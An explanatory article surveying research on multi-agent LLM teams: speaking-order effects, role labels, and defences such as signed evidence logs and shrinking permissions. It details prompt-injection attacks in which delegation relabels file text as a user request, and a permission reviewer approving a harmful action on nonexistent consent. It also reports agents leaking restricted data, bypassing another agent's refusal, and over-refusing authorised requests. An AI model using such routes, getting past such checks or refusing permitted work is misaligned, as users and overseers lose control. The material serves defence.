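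This also suggests why the results differ from those of the quiz debates. In a quiz, every agent sees the same question, so a later speaker learns other agents' opinions but few new facts. At the start of the travel meetings, each agent had preferences that the others didn't know. Listening first was therefore more useful, and an opening proposal was partly a guess about what the others wanted.

The two experiments also measure different things. Xu and colleagues counted whose original answer became the team's final answer. Kikuta counted how often proposals passed, though a later proposal could still replace one that had passed. A first speaker might have many proposals rejected and still shape the trip by deciding which places the others discuss.

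Speaking later doesn't always help, even when agents have private information. In *CalBench* (2026), a test in which agents schedule meetings without revealing more than they need to, agents that spoke first had schedules that were on average 1.84 points worse than the best possible one. Later speakers' schedules were 1.86 points worse, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. The order mattered mainly for privacy, since the first speaker has to suggest or rule out times before it sees how much the others will reveal.

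### The last answer in the context

Order can matter even if no agent speaks before another. In an experiment in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), ten agents first answered each question independently. Every agent then read all ten answers in the same sequence and answered again. No first-round answer could have influenced another, so any effect of order had to come from the answers' positions in the text.

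Accuracy rose sharply for small models when the correct answers came last. Qwen2.5-3B went from 41.2 to 64.0 percent on a set of logic puzzles. GPT-4o mini gained only 3.2 points, and the larger model qwen-plus scored 94 percent either way. Putting wrong answers last also had an effect. On a few selected questions, placing 20 wrong answers after 40 right ones swung about half of the results.

Putting the correct answer last isn't a practical way to improve accuracy, because it requires knowing the correct answer beforehand. When Zhang and colleagues instead put the answer with the most support last, the gains were mostly much smaller. But an orchestrator doesn't need to know whether an answer is correct to steer workers toward it. It could paste that answer at the end of the material it gives them, and with a small model this might well work.

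The order of answers matters less when the answers are similar. *Let Models Speak Ciphers* (2023) swapped the order in which each debater in a pair read its own answer and its partner's. The effect was negligible when both debaters ran with similar amounts of randomness, but could be significant when the amounts differed.

The first speaker has the advantage in a sequential debate, even if the last answer in the context carries extra weight. This is probably because later speakers repeat the first answer, so the most recent messages may also contain it when an agent decides.

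### Voting, consensus and judges

The rule a team uses to reach a decision can strengthen or weaken the first speaker's position. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) compared three kinds of rule using teams of three agents. Under voting, the agents discussed for three rounds and then voted on their final answers. Under consensus, each agent agreed or disagreed with the message before it, and the discussion ended once enough of them agreed. Under the judge rule, a new agent read the final answers after three rounds and wrote the team's answer.

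No decision rule did best across all tests and models. With the small model Llama 3 8B, consensus did best on a difficult knowledge test, averaging 36.0 percent against 33.5 for the judge and 31.1 for voting. On a reading test, the judge and voting both scored about 57 and consensus scored 43.6. On multi-step reasoning questions, the judge did worst with the small model but best with the larger Llama 3 70B.

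*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025), the published version of this work, reports that voting beat consensus by an average of 13.2 points on reasoning tasks. That average depends heavily on a set of murder mysteries, where the small model had trouble following the instructions under consensus. With the larger model, consensus was slightly ahead on the mysteries, but voting still led on the reading test.

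These experiments did not vary who spoke first, but they show two ways the first speaker can have an advantage. The other agents often refined the first agent's answer instead of offering their own. And if a vote was still tied after the final round, the software used the first agent's answer. Such ties were fairly common under approval voting, which lets agents support as many answers as they like. On one test of general knowledge, 59 percent of those discussions ended without a decision because the agents approved of nearly everything.

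Speaking order can also sway a judge, who makes the final decision in 39.1 percent of the debate systems surveyed in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026). In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges picked the correct side 63 percent of the time when it spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. The researchers balanced the order across debates, so the gap was not due to the correct side having better arguments when it spoke first.

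### Answering before listening

Developers can reduce these effects by having each agent write an answer before it reads anyone else's. When Kaesberg and colleagues did this in the opening round, accuracy on the multi-step reasoning questions rose by about 3.3 points. In a second version, the agents also had no speaking order in later rounds and saw only the previous round's answers. This raised accuracy by 7.4 points, though part of that gain presumably comes from the independent first drafts. The comparison covers only voting.

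Newer models may rarely change their answers once they have given them. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had models including three versions of GPT-5.6 answer 50 opinion questions independently and then debate them. Instructions to be friendly or hostile greatly changed how much agreement the models expressed, but each model's last choice matched its first in 92 to 97 percent of cases. Qian did not test different speaking orders, but if agents so rarely change their answers during a debate, the order in which they speak can have little effect on those answers.

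That stability is a drawback if the first answers are wrong or the agents have something to learn from each other. In the online shop, the planner could have the reviewer assess the code before reading the coder's report that all the tests pass. The reviewer would then be less likely to repeat the coder's conclusion. It should still read the report afterwards, because the report might mention a problem that is hard to see from the code alone.

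### Whether a small difference reaches the decision

Changing the speaking order changes much of what the agents read, but changing even a single word might be enough to redirect a discussion. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) tested this in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* with a committee of five agents that discussed three designs for a national health system over 20 rounds. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-7B, and the software always picked the most probable next token, so without interference the committee produced the same discussion every time.

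The researchers then slightly altered the model's internal calculations at chosen points. Where two tokens were almost equally probable, the text changed within the next ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials (about 12 percent). Where one token was clearly more probable, the text did not change in any of 2,560 trials.

To see whether such changes mattered, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai let 15 of the altered discussions continue to the end. The later text differed in all 15. In four, an agent's stated preferences or the committee's decision also changed, and three ended with a different final decision. They selected these cases because the text had already changed, so three in 15 is not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use. The results do show that a tiny difference can, but need not, change the decision.

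Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate once, and they note that individual disputes might end differently on another run, though their averages over 1,000 disputes should be more reliable. A developer who swaps the order of two agents and gets a different decision can't tell from that result alone whether the new order favours one side or whether any small change would have changed the outcome.

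## How does an agent know who is giving it instructions?

The speaking order and the apparent sender both affect how much a message influences the agents that read it. An agent should carry out a request from the person it works for, but not the same request on a web page it is reading. To tell the two apart, it depends on how other software has identified each sender in its context.

### Labels that the software writes

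A model receives everything as one continuous stretch of text, so the software marks where each message begins and gives it a role to show where it came from. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, has five roles. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from the person using it. Assistant messages are the model's own earlier replies, and tool messages contain the output of programs such as a web search.

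The application sets these roles, and the model cannot change them. Developers can send any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages, including "assistant" messages that no model wrote. The user role is also a catch-all for data the model needs. A user label therefore shows that the application put text in the user role, but doesn't prove that a person typed it. In applications that other companies build on OpenAI's models, the model can't tell whether there is a user separate from the developer.

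### Two companies' rules about whom to obey

The roles matter because OpenAI ranks them in what it calls a chain of command. The company's fixed rules come first, followed by system, developer and user messages, and then by guidelines that context alone can override. Assistant messages, tool messages and quoted text have no authority. A model should ignore instructions in them unless a message with authority says otherwise, as when a user asks an agent to follow the steps in a particular file. If two messages of equal rank conflict, the model should follow the later one.

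None of the five roles is for a fellow agent, so developers have to fit a team's messages into roles meant for a conversation between a person and a model. An orchestrator that calls a worker as a tool receives the worker's report as tool output. If the coder in the online shop ended its report with "skip the reviewer", the planner should treat that as information, not an order. In the other direction, coding tools commonly deliver an orchestrator's task to a worker as a user message. The planner's words, which had no authority as an assistant message in its own context, then have a user's authority in the coder's context.

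In a group chat, if the software labelled messages from all the other agents as user messages, the rule that later messages override earlier ones would favour whichever agent spoke last.

OpenAI's own multi-agent service uses more specific labels. It inserts a developer message explaining that messages from other agents arrive with a type (such as a new task or a final answer), a recipient, a sender and the text. Each agent's name is a path such as "/root/reviewer/tester", which shows its place in the tree. The developer message describes the root as "the primary agent", but contains no rule for a worker whose task conflicts with what the user wanted. The sender's name also doesn't show where the sender got its material. For example, a task from the root could include a sentence that the root copied from a web page.

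People may have trouble checking the wording afterwards because the service encrypts messages between agents. *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, similarly stored delegated tasks on the developer's computer only in encrypted form when using some newer models. An update in July 2026 also removed the tasks from the list of agents.

Anthropic bases authority on who the parties are rather than on how messages are labelled. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, defines Claude's principals as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act, mainly Anthropic, the operators who build applications with Claude, and the users of those applications. Third parties in a conversation may have interests that Claude should consider, but they aren't principals. Anthropic generally prefers judgement to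 strict rules, and acknowledges that Claude often has limited context, can't always verify what it reads, and may be the target of deliberate deception.

However a company sets out its rules, the model still has to work out who wrote each message. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the constitution on this point, using the example of a user who claims to be a nurse to get a different answer. If the claim alone works, people will learn to make it, so the model should ask for signals that are hard to fake. Agents face the same problem when another agent writes "the owner has approved this."

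Both companies' documents also describe how their models are intended to behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company usually writes the spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its present models, and its production models don't yet fully follow it. Even a model that followed the spec perfectly could obey the wrong party if the software attached the wrong label to a message.

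### How text from a file becomes a user's request

Prompt injection is text planted in material that an agent reads, to make the agent follow it as an instruction. Companies train models to resist it, partly by teaching them to distrust instructions in tool output. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that delegation can undo this protection even when no model misreads a label.

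The fault occurs in three steps. First, the main agent reads a file, and the text enters its context as tool output. The agent then includes some of that text in a task for a worker. Finally, the software starts the worker and presents the task as a user message, without recording that part of it came from a file. In the paper's notation, P(c) is the level at which a piece of text c first enters the system. The levels, from lowest to highest, are tool, user and system. An "instruction privilege escalation" occurs when the software later presents c at a level higher than P(c).

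One demonstration used a server program that openly allowed outsiders to run commands on the computer. When GPT-5.5 read a file containing a request to start the server, it identified the danger and refused. But when the main agent passed the request to a worker running on the same model, the worker started the server.

He and colleagues then switched on an automatic permission reviewer, a separate model that checks proposed actions. The reviewer correctly rated the action as high risk, but allowed it because "the user explicitly approved this exact action". No user had approved anything, but the delegated task carried a user label and the reviewer treated it as consent.

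The main experiment covered six coding tools, each with a different model, and 13 harmful goals such as stealing a key or deleting a database. The user had only asked the tool to set up a harmless to-do application, and the attacker controlled only files in the project. Three older kinds of attack, which leave the planted text at the tool level, succeeded in 16 of 234 combinations of method, tool and goal. None of these attacks succeeded when the permission reviewer, which three of the tools offer, was on. Attacks through delegation achieved all 13 goals on all six tools, and the reviewer did not stop any of them on the three tools that offer it.

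Those totals overstate how reliable the attacks were, because a goal counted as a success if any one of up to ten attempts worked. The success rate per attempt ranged from 31.7 percent on Claude Code to 100 percent on Codex. Once the software had relabelled the text, the attacks succeeded 86.7 to 100 percent of the time. Most of the resistance therefore came from main agents that didn't pass the text on, since workers that received it rarely resisted.

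Models don't follow every instruction that carries a high-ranking label. In a variant of the attack, He and colleagues put their text in a custom worker's settings, which the software loads at the system level. When the text spelled out the harmful behaviour, the attack succeeded in 55 of 117 combinations of goal and setup, and in none of the 26 on Claude Code. When the harmful part was in a separate file, the attack succeeded in all 117, and the workers mostly followed the prescribed steps without inspecting the file.

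The same relabelling also happens with a single agent. Some coding tools let an agent store a goal or schedule a task, then later present the stored text to it as a user message. A study by He and colleagues tested four such routes across three tools, and each route achieved all 13 of the study's goals.

One remedy would be to give each task the lowest rank of anything that went into it, but then a worker that obeyed the ranking could do almost nothing, because most useful tasks draw on files or web pages. Labelling each passage separately would preserve more of the task, but the software would have to track which source led to which words in the model's output. That is difficult because orchestrators tend to rewrite what they have read, and sometimes a summary replaces the user's request altogether.

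### When an agent's edits look like system policy

An agent's own text can also gain a higher rank without any attacker. Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, ran 365 simulations with five agents each, mostly to study how a hidden coordinator affects a group. All agents in the main experiment ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Each group had one of three structures. In some, a visible leader summarised the discussion at set points under its own name. In others, a hidden orchestrator edited and redistributed messages at set points, and the workers saw the results under the notice "Team policy has been updated". The rest had no leader. In half of the setups, every agent also received a long list of ethical principles and an instruction to check each reply against them.

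Fukui screened the workers' writing for words suggesting they had noticed the orchestrator. The 260 checks produced 16 hits, all about something else, such as censorship in China. The workers apparently took a fellow agent's edits for messages from the system, and nothing in their contexts indicated otherwise.

In the first half of the experiment, the groups shared a house in which an automated manager made increasingly coercive demands. Agents could speak publicly, whisper to each other, or write a private monologue that only the researcher saw. Fukui combined three counts into a "dissociation index":

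DI = z(share of actions that were monologue) + z(protective words) − z(sexual words)

Here z is each count's distance from the average in standard deviations. A high score means a group wrote more in private and used more protective language and less sexual language.

Among groups with the ethical principles, those with a hidden orchestrator scored 0.653 on average and those with a visible leader scored −0.341. The gap between these averages, divided by the typical spread of scores (Hedges' g), was 0.975, with an interval from 0.481 to 1.548. Leaderless groups scored −0.079. Group structure significantly affected the index, but the ethical principles did not. The principles did reduce markers of deliberation by 1.02 standard deviations and recognition of other agents as individuals by 1.27.

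The hidden orchestrators were the most affected, scoring 3.56 standard deviations above the workers in their own groups. They spoke less in public and wrote more in private, whereas visible leaders dominated the discussion. The hidden orchestrators may partly have been following their instructions, which described them as behind-the-scenes coordinators unknown to the members. Because the index pools all five agents, the orchestrator's monologues also raise its group's score. The effect on the unaware workers was smaller, at 0.50.

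The visible leader and the hidden orchestrator also differed in more than visibility. The leader summarised the discussion, while the orchestrator edited messages and passed the edits off as policy. Workers might have reacted to the editing, the official-sounding label, or both. A fairer comparison would have an orchestrator make the same edits with and without its name attached.

In the second half of the experiment, the groups reviewed a software specification with three planted errors. Every group in every condition found at least one. Fukui concludes that checking a team's output can miss distortions in its internal state. But because every group succeeded by this measure, the result is equally compatible with the hidden orchestrator making no practical difference to this kind of work.

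The study relies on keyword counts, which may be a poor measure of any internal state a model might have. The evidence also comes mainly from one model. Fukui tried Llama 3.3 70B in pilot runs, but the share of its groups that found any error fell from 89 to 11 percent over three small rounds. The study was registered partly in retrospect, after Fukui had collected the data from the shared-house scenario but before the analysis began. The experiment provides better evidence that workers can fail to recognise a disguised orchestrator than that the disguise harms them.

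### What models do with information about the sender

Accurate labels help only if the software passes them on and the model uses them well. *SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examined both conditions in single agents that read other people's documents and messages.

Researchers first traced what the model receives in four related open-source systems that connect agents to chat apps and tools. OpenClaw works out whether the sender is the agent's owner, but uses the answer only to block certain tools. NemoClaw adds a list of chats that may reach the agent and otherwise keeps OpenClaw's prompt. SecLawAI gives the model a chat number and the sender's first name, which nobody has verified and several people might share. IronClaw keeps a stable identifier for each user, but drops it before the message reaches the model.

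None of the four tells the model what the user is allowed to do. OpenClaw's developers chose this because they designed it as a personal assistant for "one trusted operator". The choice is easier to defend when the agent has a single owner than when several people in an office share it.

Siu and colleagues then tested ten models on 135 pairs of scenarios in a fictional consulting firm. The scenarios in each pair had the same request and document but different right answers. In one pair, a user asks the agent to complete the action items in a memo, which include emailing a client's contact list to a colleague. The agent should send the list if a verified member of staff wrote the memo, but not if an unverified outsider did.

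In another 45 pairs, the user asks for something directly and only the user's permissions change. These pairs test for a "confused deputy", a party with legitimate permission that is misled into using it for someone who lacks it. In the last 45, a trusted colleague asks in a memo for an action that the session may or may not permit. A model passed a pair only if it handled both scenarios correctly, so a model that always acted or always refused would score zero.

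The table shows the results across all ten models, as percentages of pairs. "Permissions" means a list of what the current session may do.

| What the model was told | Both correct | Acted in both | Acted in neither | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about sender or permissions | 5.8 | 55.2 | 34.4 | 4.7 |
| The source of each document | 20.1 | 43.0 | 34.3 | 2.5 |
| The sender and permissions | 45.9 | 15.1 | 37.4 | 1.6 |
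| Source, sender and permissions | 49.3 | 13.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |

Without the extra information, the model received the same text in both scenarios, so it could pass only by happening to answer that text in two different ways. The 5.8 percent in the first row therefore reflects chance rather than skill. The more informative result is that models carried out both requests in over half the pairs.

With all the information, models refused 86 percent of unauthorised requests, up from 40 percent. But they carried out only about 63 percent of authorised ones, hardly more than before. In an audit of 500 such failures, 22 percent were refusals because the material seemed sensitive, even though the agent had permission to use it. In another 12 percent, the model wrongly claimed that some authorisation was missing. The test's limit of five turns also caused some failures, but removing those cases would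 raise the completion rate for authorised requests only to about 67 percent.

Grok 4.20 completed 79 percent of authorised requests but refused only 32 percent of unauthorised ones. By contrast, GPT-5.4 and three other models refused nearly every unauthorised request but completed only 33 to 61 percent of authorised ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 64.4 percent of pairs correct.

Siu and colleagues also calculated that a perfect software check that blocked every unauthorised action would raise the share of correct pairs only to 63 percent, because it couldn't make a model act when it should. For the pairs that depend on permissions, such a check would be simple to build, since the software only has to look up a list. For the memos, the software would have to trace the action to the document that led to it. Delegation creates the same tracking problem, and for now a label in the context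 may be the best available signal.

Such labels can also be forged. When the researchers put a false label or a false grant of permission inside a document, models followed it in 25 of 300 runs. Six of the ten models never did, but DeepSeek V3.2 accepted 9 of 15 false permissions. The test covered models released by spring 2026 and had no orchestrator or workers. In a team, the software could also lose or change the label at each handover.

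### What a signature proves

Cryptography can prevent the simplest kind of forgery. A sender signs a message with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the key's holder signed it and that nobody has altered it since. A valid signature doesn't prove that the message is true, and a verified name might even make the receiver more trusting without making it better at spotting errors.

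*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks another to refund $120. The first agent says that a person has approved the refund, that the tests passed, and that it has looked up the order. Its signature on the message will be valid even if an attacker has misled it or the model has invented a successful test. The second agent knows exactly who is making the claims but has reason to doubt that agent.

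Ghosh's proposal, Proof-Carrying Messages, attaches evidence to each claim. A separate service, the signer, holds the keys and keeps a log of the agent's tool calls. The agent can request log entries but can't write to the log. For important actions, another program runs the tool and reports the result to the signer, so the agent can't misreport it. The agent then sends the relevant entries with its message.

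The receiver needs to check that these entries are in the log without downloading all of it. The log is a Merkle tree, which combines short digital fingerprints of the entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint represents the whole log. To prove that an entry is in a log of n entries, the sender supplies about log₂ n fingerprints, or about 20 for a million entries. The receiver uses them and the entry to recompute the fingerprint of the whole log, then compares the result with the one the signer signed.

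Each claim then counts as proven, unproven or failed. It is proven only if a party other than the agent recorded the event. It is unproven if the evidence is missing, shows less than the agent claims, or consists only of the agent's own report. It fails if it is malformed or if the records contradict it. In the online shop, the coder's claim that "all tests pass" would be proven if a separate program had run the tests and recorded the result, but unproven if the coder had run them itself.

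Evidence can be genuine but irrelevant. Agents name their own tool calls, so an approved call named "refund-81-approved" might have read a file instead of issuing a refund. The receiver has to check what the person approved. Programs may also interpret the same text differently. Some read the network address 0127.0.0.1 as 87.0.0.1 and others as 127.0.0.1, and a dishonest sender could exploit the difference. Ghosh's protocol treats claims with such ambiguities as unproven.

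Ghosh tested Proof-Carrying Messages on 926 messages from real runs, of which 712 contained lies. An ordinary agent-to-agent protocol accepted every lie, and models of six deployed protocols accepted between 504 and 712. Proof-Carrying Messages rejected 626 lies, accepted 76 with a warning that a claim was unproven, and accepted the other ten (1.4 percent) without a warning. A receiver that ignored the warnings would accept 86 lies, or about 12 percent.

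All ten undetected lies used stale evidence. The sender cited a passing test run, although the code had since changed and the tests now failed. The log proves that something happened but not that it is still true, and the sender can leave out later entries that would reveal the change. Ghosh designed both the protocol and the test, and compared the protocol with simulations of its rivals, so an independent test might find other weaknesses.

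The protocol doesn't make an agent's intentions trustworthy either, since a misled agent can still ask for anything it has permission to request. It also requires trusting the signer instead of the agent. If the coder's account could reach the signer's keys or write to its log, a proven claim would be no more reliable than the coder's own statement, so Ghosh recommends running the signer under a different account or on a different machine.

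## Who may authorise an action, and how is permission passed on?

An agent may know who sent a message and have evidence for every claim in it, but not know whether the sender was entitled to approve the action. Zhu and colleagues separate that question from the others by drawing three maps of a team, one for delivering messages, one for authorising actions and one for triggering them.

### A 100-dollar reimbursement

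In their example, someone claims $100 in expenses that the company has not approved. A relay, an agent that only passes messages along, delivers a signed message to the agent that handles payments, stating that the expense is approved. The company's policy requires signatures from any two of three designated principals. (A principal here is anyone with an independent credential, whether a person or a program.)

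If an attacker controls one of the three principals, the false approval carries one valid signature. The relay can still deliver it, and the payment agent may treat it as genuine and request the payment. But the payment tool has a tool gate, ordinary program code that checks an action against a policy before it takes effect. The policy requires two signatures, so the gate blocks the payment. If the attacker controls two principals, the false approval satisfies the policy, and the payment goes through when the agent requests it.

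For an action x, let Qₓ be the list of groups whose joint signatures authorise it. The gate accepts a proof only if it refers to this exact action, is recent enough, and carries the signatures of every member of at least one group in Qₓ. Multiple signatures from the same principal count as one.

Zhu and colleagues define the authority cut as the size of the smallest such group:

κ(x) = min |Q|, over all groups Q in Qₓ

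The authority cut is the number of signers an attacker must control to produce a false approval that the gate will accept. It is one if a single signer is enough and two under a two-of-three policy. The scores that Chen and colleagues use instead count everyone needed to bring about an outcome. In the online shop, publishing a change may require the planner, the coder and the reviewer, but if the publishing tool needs only the reviewer's signature, the authority cut is one.

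The measure depends on four assumptions:

- Each principal controls its own credential, and nobody can forge or share one.
- Honest principals don't sign false claims that they have no support for.
- Principals under the attacker's control can sign any properly formed false claim.
- The gate has no independent way to check the facts.

For the gate to protect the money, every route to a payment must also pass through it.

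The first assumption could easily fail in a team of agents. If three agents run under one account and can all read the same keys, an attacker who takes over one of them can sign for all three. The second assumption may also be optimistic for agents that run on the same model and read the same misleading report, since they might all sign in good faith.

### What the models requested and what the gate allowed

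Zhu and colleagues tested the three maps separately on simulated tasks. Each task had two versions with the same message, which was true in one and false in the other. The models couldn't tell the versions apart, so the tests measured how readily they acted on a claim, not how well they judged whether it was true.

Changing the route of a message while keeping its final wording fixed made no large difference, as one would expect if the acting agent reads the same words either way. None of 27 comparisons across four models showed a change of at least ten percentage points with a confidence interval that excluded zero. When relays could rewrite the message, the route mattered for some models. Under one signing policy, the rate of actions carried out on false claims differed between two routes by 33 points for GPT-5.4 and 17 for Claude Sonnet 5. The difference was 7 points in the opposite direction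 for Llama 4 Maverick and zero for Nemotron 3 Super. A relay with no right to approve an action can therefore still affect the outcome by rewording the message.

Information about the sender's identity had mixed effects. Claude never chose the protected action, whatever the message showed about its source. Llama chose it for 98 percent of false claims, with or without a verified identity. Nemotron's rate for false claims fell from 50 percent to zero when the message showed a verified identity, but rose to 83 percent when it showed irrelevant metadata. With a verified identity, Nemotron also stopped acting on true claims. In an earlier experiment, where the sender had delegated authority as well as a verified identity, Claude and Nemotron acted on false claims 33 to 42 percentage points more often, and their rates for true claims rose by about as much.

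Agents can also be more likely to repeat a false claim when its sender has power over them. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated a company where a reporter blamed an outside supplier for an outage that could be traced in the logs to an internal change. Reviewers publicly repeated the false explanation in 20 percent of runs when the reporter was a vice-president who controlled their staffing and appraisals, and in 1.7 percent when the reporter was an intern. The rates differed mainly because reviewers investigated the vice-president's claim less. Across all 480 runs, 37 of the 42 reviewers who opened no relevant record repeated the claim, while those who opened one almost never did.

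A tool gate limits the damage from this kind of deference. In another test by Zhu and colleagues, each model faced 240 false claims with invalid proofs. Nemotron requested the protected action in 52.1 percent of them and Llama in 54.2 percent, compared with 0.8 percent for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude. The gate blocked all 257 requests, as expected, because its code rejects invalid proofs. Still, the result shows that judging a team only by what its models request, or only by what its tools carry out, can be misleading. After each refusal, the software showed the model the true record, and the model chose a safe next step every time.

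The gate can't stop a false claim that has enough valid signatures. In a test with Llama, the gate carried out no false actions when the attacker controlled fewer signers than the authority cut, and all of them when the attacker controlled enough. The 100 percent figure is weak evidence about models in general, because Claude and Nemotron were excluded after failing a preliminary test of their behaviour, which may have selected for a model that acts readily.

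Requiring more signatures may also make a team less useful. In a separate experiment, Claude requested the protected action for 40 percent of false claims when an attacker controlled the only signer needed. This fell to 3.3 percent when the policy required two of three signers and the attacker controlled two. But Claude also acted on 0.8 percent of true claims under that policy, so it seems to have avoided false payments mostly because it rarely paid at all.

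### Using another agent's permission

In the confused deputy problem, a properly authorised request serves someone who had no right to make it. Siu and colleagues tested this in single agents. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, compare it with a known weakness of Android phones, where an app without access to the user's location could get it through the settings app. An ordinary message between agents can have the same effect. An orchestrator is also a confused deputy if an outside document misleads it into misrouting tasks.

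Ma and colleagues show that no attacker is needed. In their experiment, a low-ranking employee asks an assistant a legitimate planning question, such as what a project's third-quarter budget is. The assistant can read only a public directory, so it passes the question to a specialist in finance, human resources or security. The specialist, which can read the full record, answers the question, and the assistant relays that answer to the employee.

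The researchers ran this 90 times, with ten models in three departments. Restricted information reached the employee in 70 runs (78 percent), though the employee had not asked for it. In one run, a finance specialist disclosed a sealed bid of $2,437,910 and three other restricted items. Specialists revealed restricted information in 73 runs, and assistants passed it on in all but three of those. The rate varied by model, from one run in nine to all nine. The specialists withheld some things, and none revealed a colleague's pay, but they revealed performance ratings in 21 of the 30 human resources runs.

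Ma and colleagues deliberately made the set-up vulnerable. They told specialists to trust internal colleagues and give complete answers, and the assistant's message didn't include the employee's permissions. The specialists could have asked about these permissions using a tool that sent questions to the agent that had delegated the task. They used the tool in six runs, always after reading the record and only to ask a business question, such as which fiscal year the employee meant. The replies also included the employee's permissions, but no specialist used them to limit its answer. The tool's description didn't mention permissions, so the models had little reason to think of using it to check them.

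Sending the employee's permissions with the task worked much better. In the repaired version, every delegation had to include the employee's identity, the relevant record, the fields the employee could see, and the question. The software took the first three from its own trusted data and rejected any delegation that lacked them. In 20 new runs, no restricted information reached the employee. In one run, the assistant failed three times to delegate in the required form, then answered from the public directory and suggested confirming the budget with the project's owner.

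Twenty clean runs are still compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 16 percent. The new runs also used GPT-5.6 Sol, which wasn't among the ten models in the original experiment, so the change of model may explain part of the improvement. All 20 runs passed the usefulness test, but an answer needed only one relevant keyword to pass. The specialist also still had the full record after the repair. The software guaranteed that the specialist received the list of permitted fields, but the specialist still had to follow an instruction to keep to it. A stricter system would remove the restricted fields before the specialist read the record.

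### Permission that can only shrink

An agent that delegates a task usually has to pass on some permission with it. Attenuation is the rule that this permission may shrink at each step but never grow. In the online shop, a planner with permission to edit and publish could give the coder permission to edit only. The coder could then give another agent permission to edit a single file, but not to publish.

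*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that enforces this rule outside the model. In its example, a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract, and the orchestrator gives the formatting to a worker. One clause is a malicious instruction to send the contract's restrictive covenants to an outside web address. If the worker has inherited all of the orchestrator's permissions, it may be able to obey. It might also create another worker with even broader access, or keep working after the user has cancelled the task.

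DelegateGuard gives every agent a grant that names its holder and purpose, the kinds of data it may handle, the operations it may perform, the destinations it may send to, and how many further levels of delegation it allows. For a parent grant p and a child grant c, the software requires:

data(c) ⊆ data(p), operations(c) ⊆ operations(p), destinations(c) ⊆ destinations(p), depth(c) < depth(p)

The child's purpose must also fall within the parent's. In the contract example, the orchestrator may read, transform, send and delegate, while the formatter may only transform the text and send it to the user. The system checks each action against the proposing agent's grant. It also checks that nobody has cancelled that grant or any grant above it, so cancelling the orchestrator's grant stops every worker below it.

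Two small open models proposed the action the attacker wanted in 42 and 44 of 45 attacks, and DelegateGuard blocked every attempt. These attempts all broke an explicit rule, so the result mainly confirms that the software works as designed. In a longer, more demanding test, agents could talk to each other and try again after a refusal. Without protection, 38 of 45 attacked workflows leaked confidential data. With DelegateGuard, nine did, and the agents completed all 45 matching tasks that were not attacked.

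All nine leaks came from a code-review task, where the worker had to post its comments on a public page. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no system of this kind can prevent such leaks. A check that ignores a message's content must treat a harmless comment and a secret alike if they have the same sender, purpose, data label, operation and destination, so allowing the comment also allows the secret. A filter that searched outgoing text for secrets stopped every leak in a scripted version of the test, but it let agents complete only 20 percent of legitimate tasks, because many of them involved sending confidential data to someone entitled to it.

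In the scripted test, a simple list of allowed destinations prevented leaks at least as well as DelegateGuard. Attenuated grants helped in ten other cases, where a worker either acted after the user had cancelled the task or sent the wrong data to an allowed destination. DelegateGuard blocked all ten, whereas the list allowed them.

Attenuation also can't correct a first grant that is too broad. When the researchers added one outside web address to the grant for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, even though DelegateGuard was working correctly, because the destination was now permitted. Someone still has to decide what the task needs before any agent starts work, and DelegateGuard leaves that to templates, company rules and confirmation by the user.

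### Permitted actions that add up to a forbidden one

Several agents can each stay within their permissions and together break a rule. Ma and colleagues simulated a company where five service agents could each pay a customer up to $20 without approval, while company policy limited the total to $40 per quarter. In 47 of 60 runs, the agents exceeded the $40 limit with payments of $20 or less. In one run, a customer had already received $40 when the billing agent looked up the total and paid another $10. The next agent saw a total of $50 and paid $15 more.

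A check on the running total at the point of payment kept every total within the limit in 20 new runs. But the check didn't stop agents from evading a refusal. In some of those runs, after the finance agent rejected a payment, another agent made it under its own right to approve small sums.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a system that takes earlier actions into account. In the Agentic Principal Chain, permission has four parts: the resources an agent may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D), and the combinations of actions it may not take (X). When one agent delegates to another, the software combines the first agent's scope with the scope of the second agent's role:

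S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The worker keeps only the permissions that both scopes contain, but every ban in either scope applies to it. A ban can cover a combination of actions, so an agent might be allowed to read confidential files and to send outside email, but not to do both in the same session. Bans can also cover longer sequences, such as reading a file, copying it elsewhere and then sending the copy to a colleague.

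Before each action, the software makes six checks:

1. The agent has a verified identity in the chain of delegation.
2. The action is within the agent's scope, completes no banned combination, and stays within budgets such as the number of irreversible actions.
3. The request belongs to this task and this version of the policy.
4. A high-impact action has a single-use approval for exactly that action.
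5. The software can record the action in a log.
6. The action fits the task that the user declared at the start.

Muruaga tested the system on AgentDojo, a public set of tasks for agents that use tools. The test inserted the attacker's action straight after the first legitimate one, so the model's own resistance did not affect the results. The system stopped every attempt to send out data or money, whereas such attempts succeeded 75 to 100 percent of the time without protection. It cut the success rate of destructive actions from 38.6 to 4.0 percent, and that of other manipulation from 90.5 to 12.1 percent. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used the same type of action as the user's own task, such as adding a false calendar event when the user had asked for a real one.

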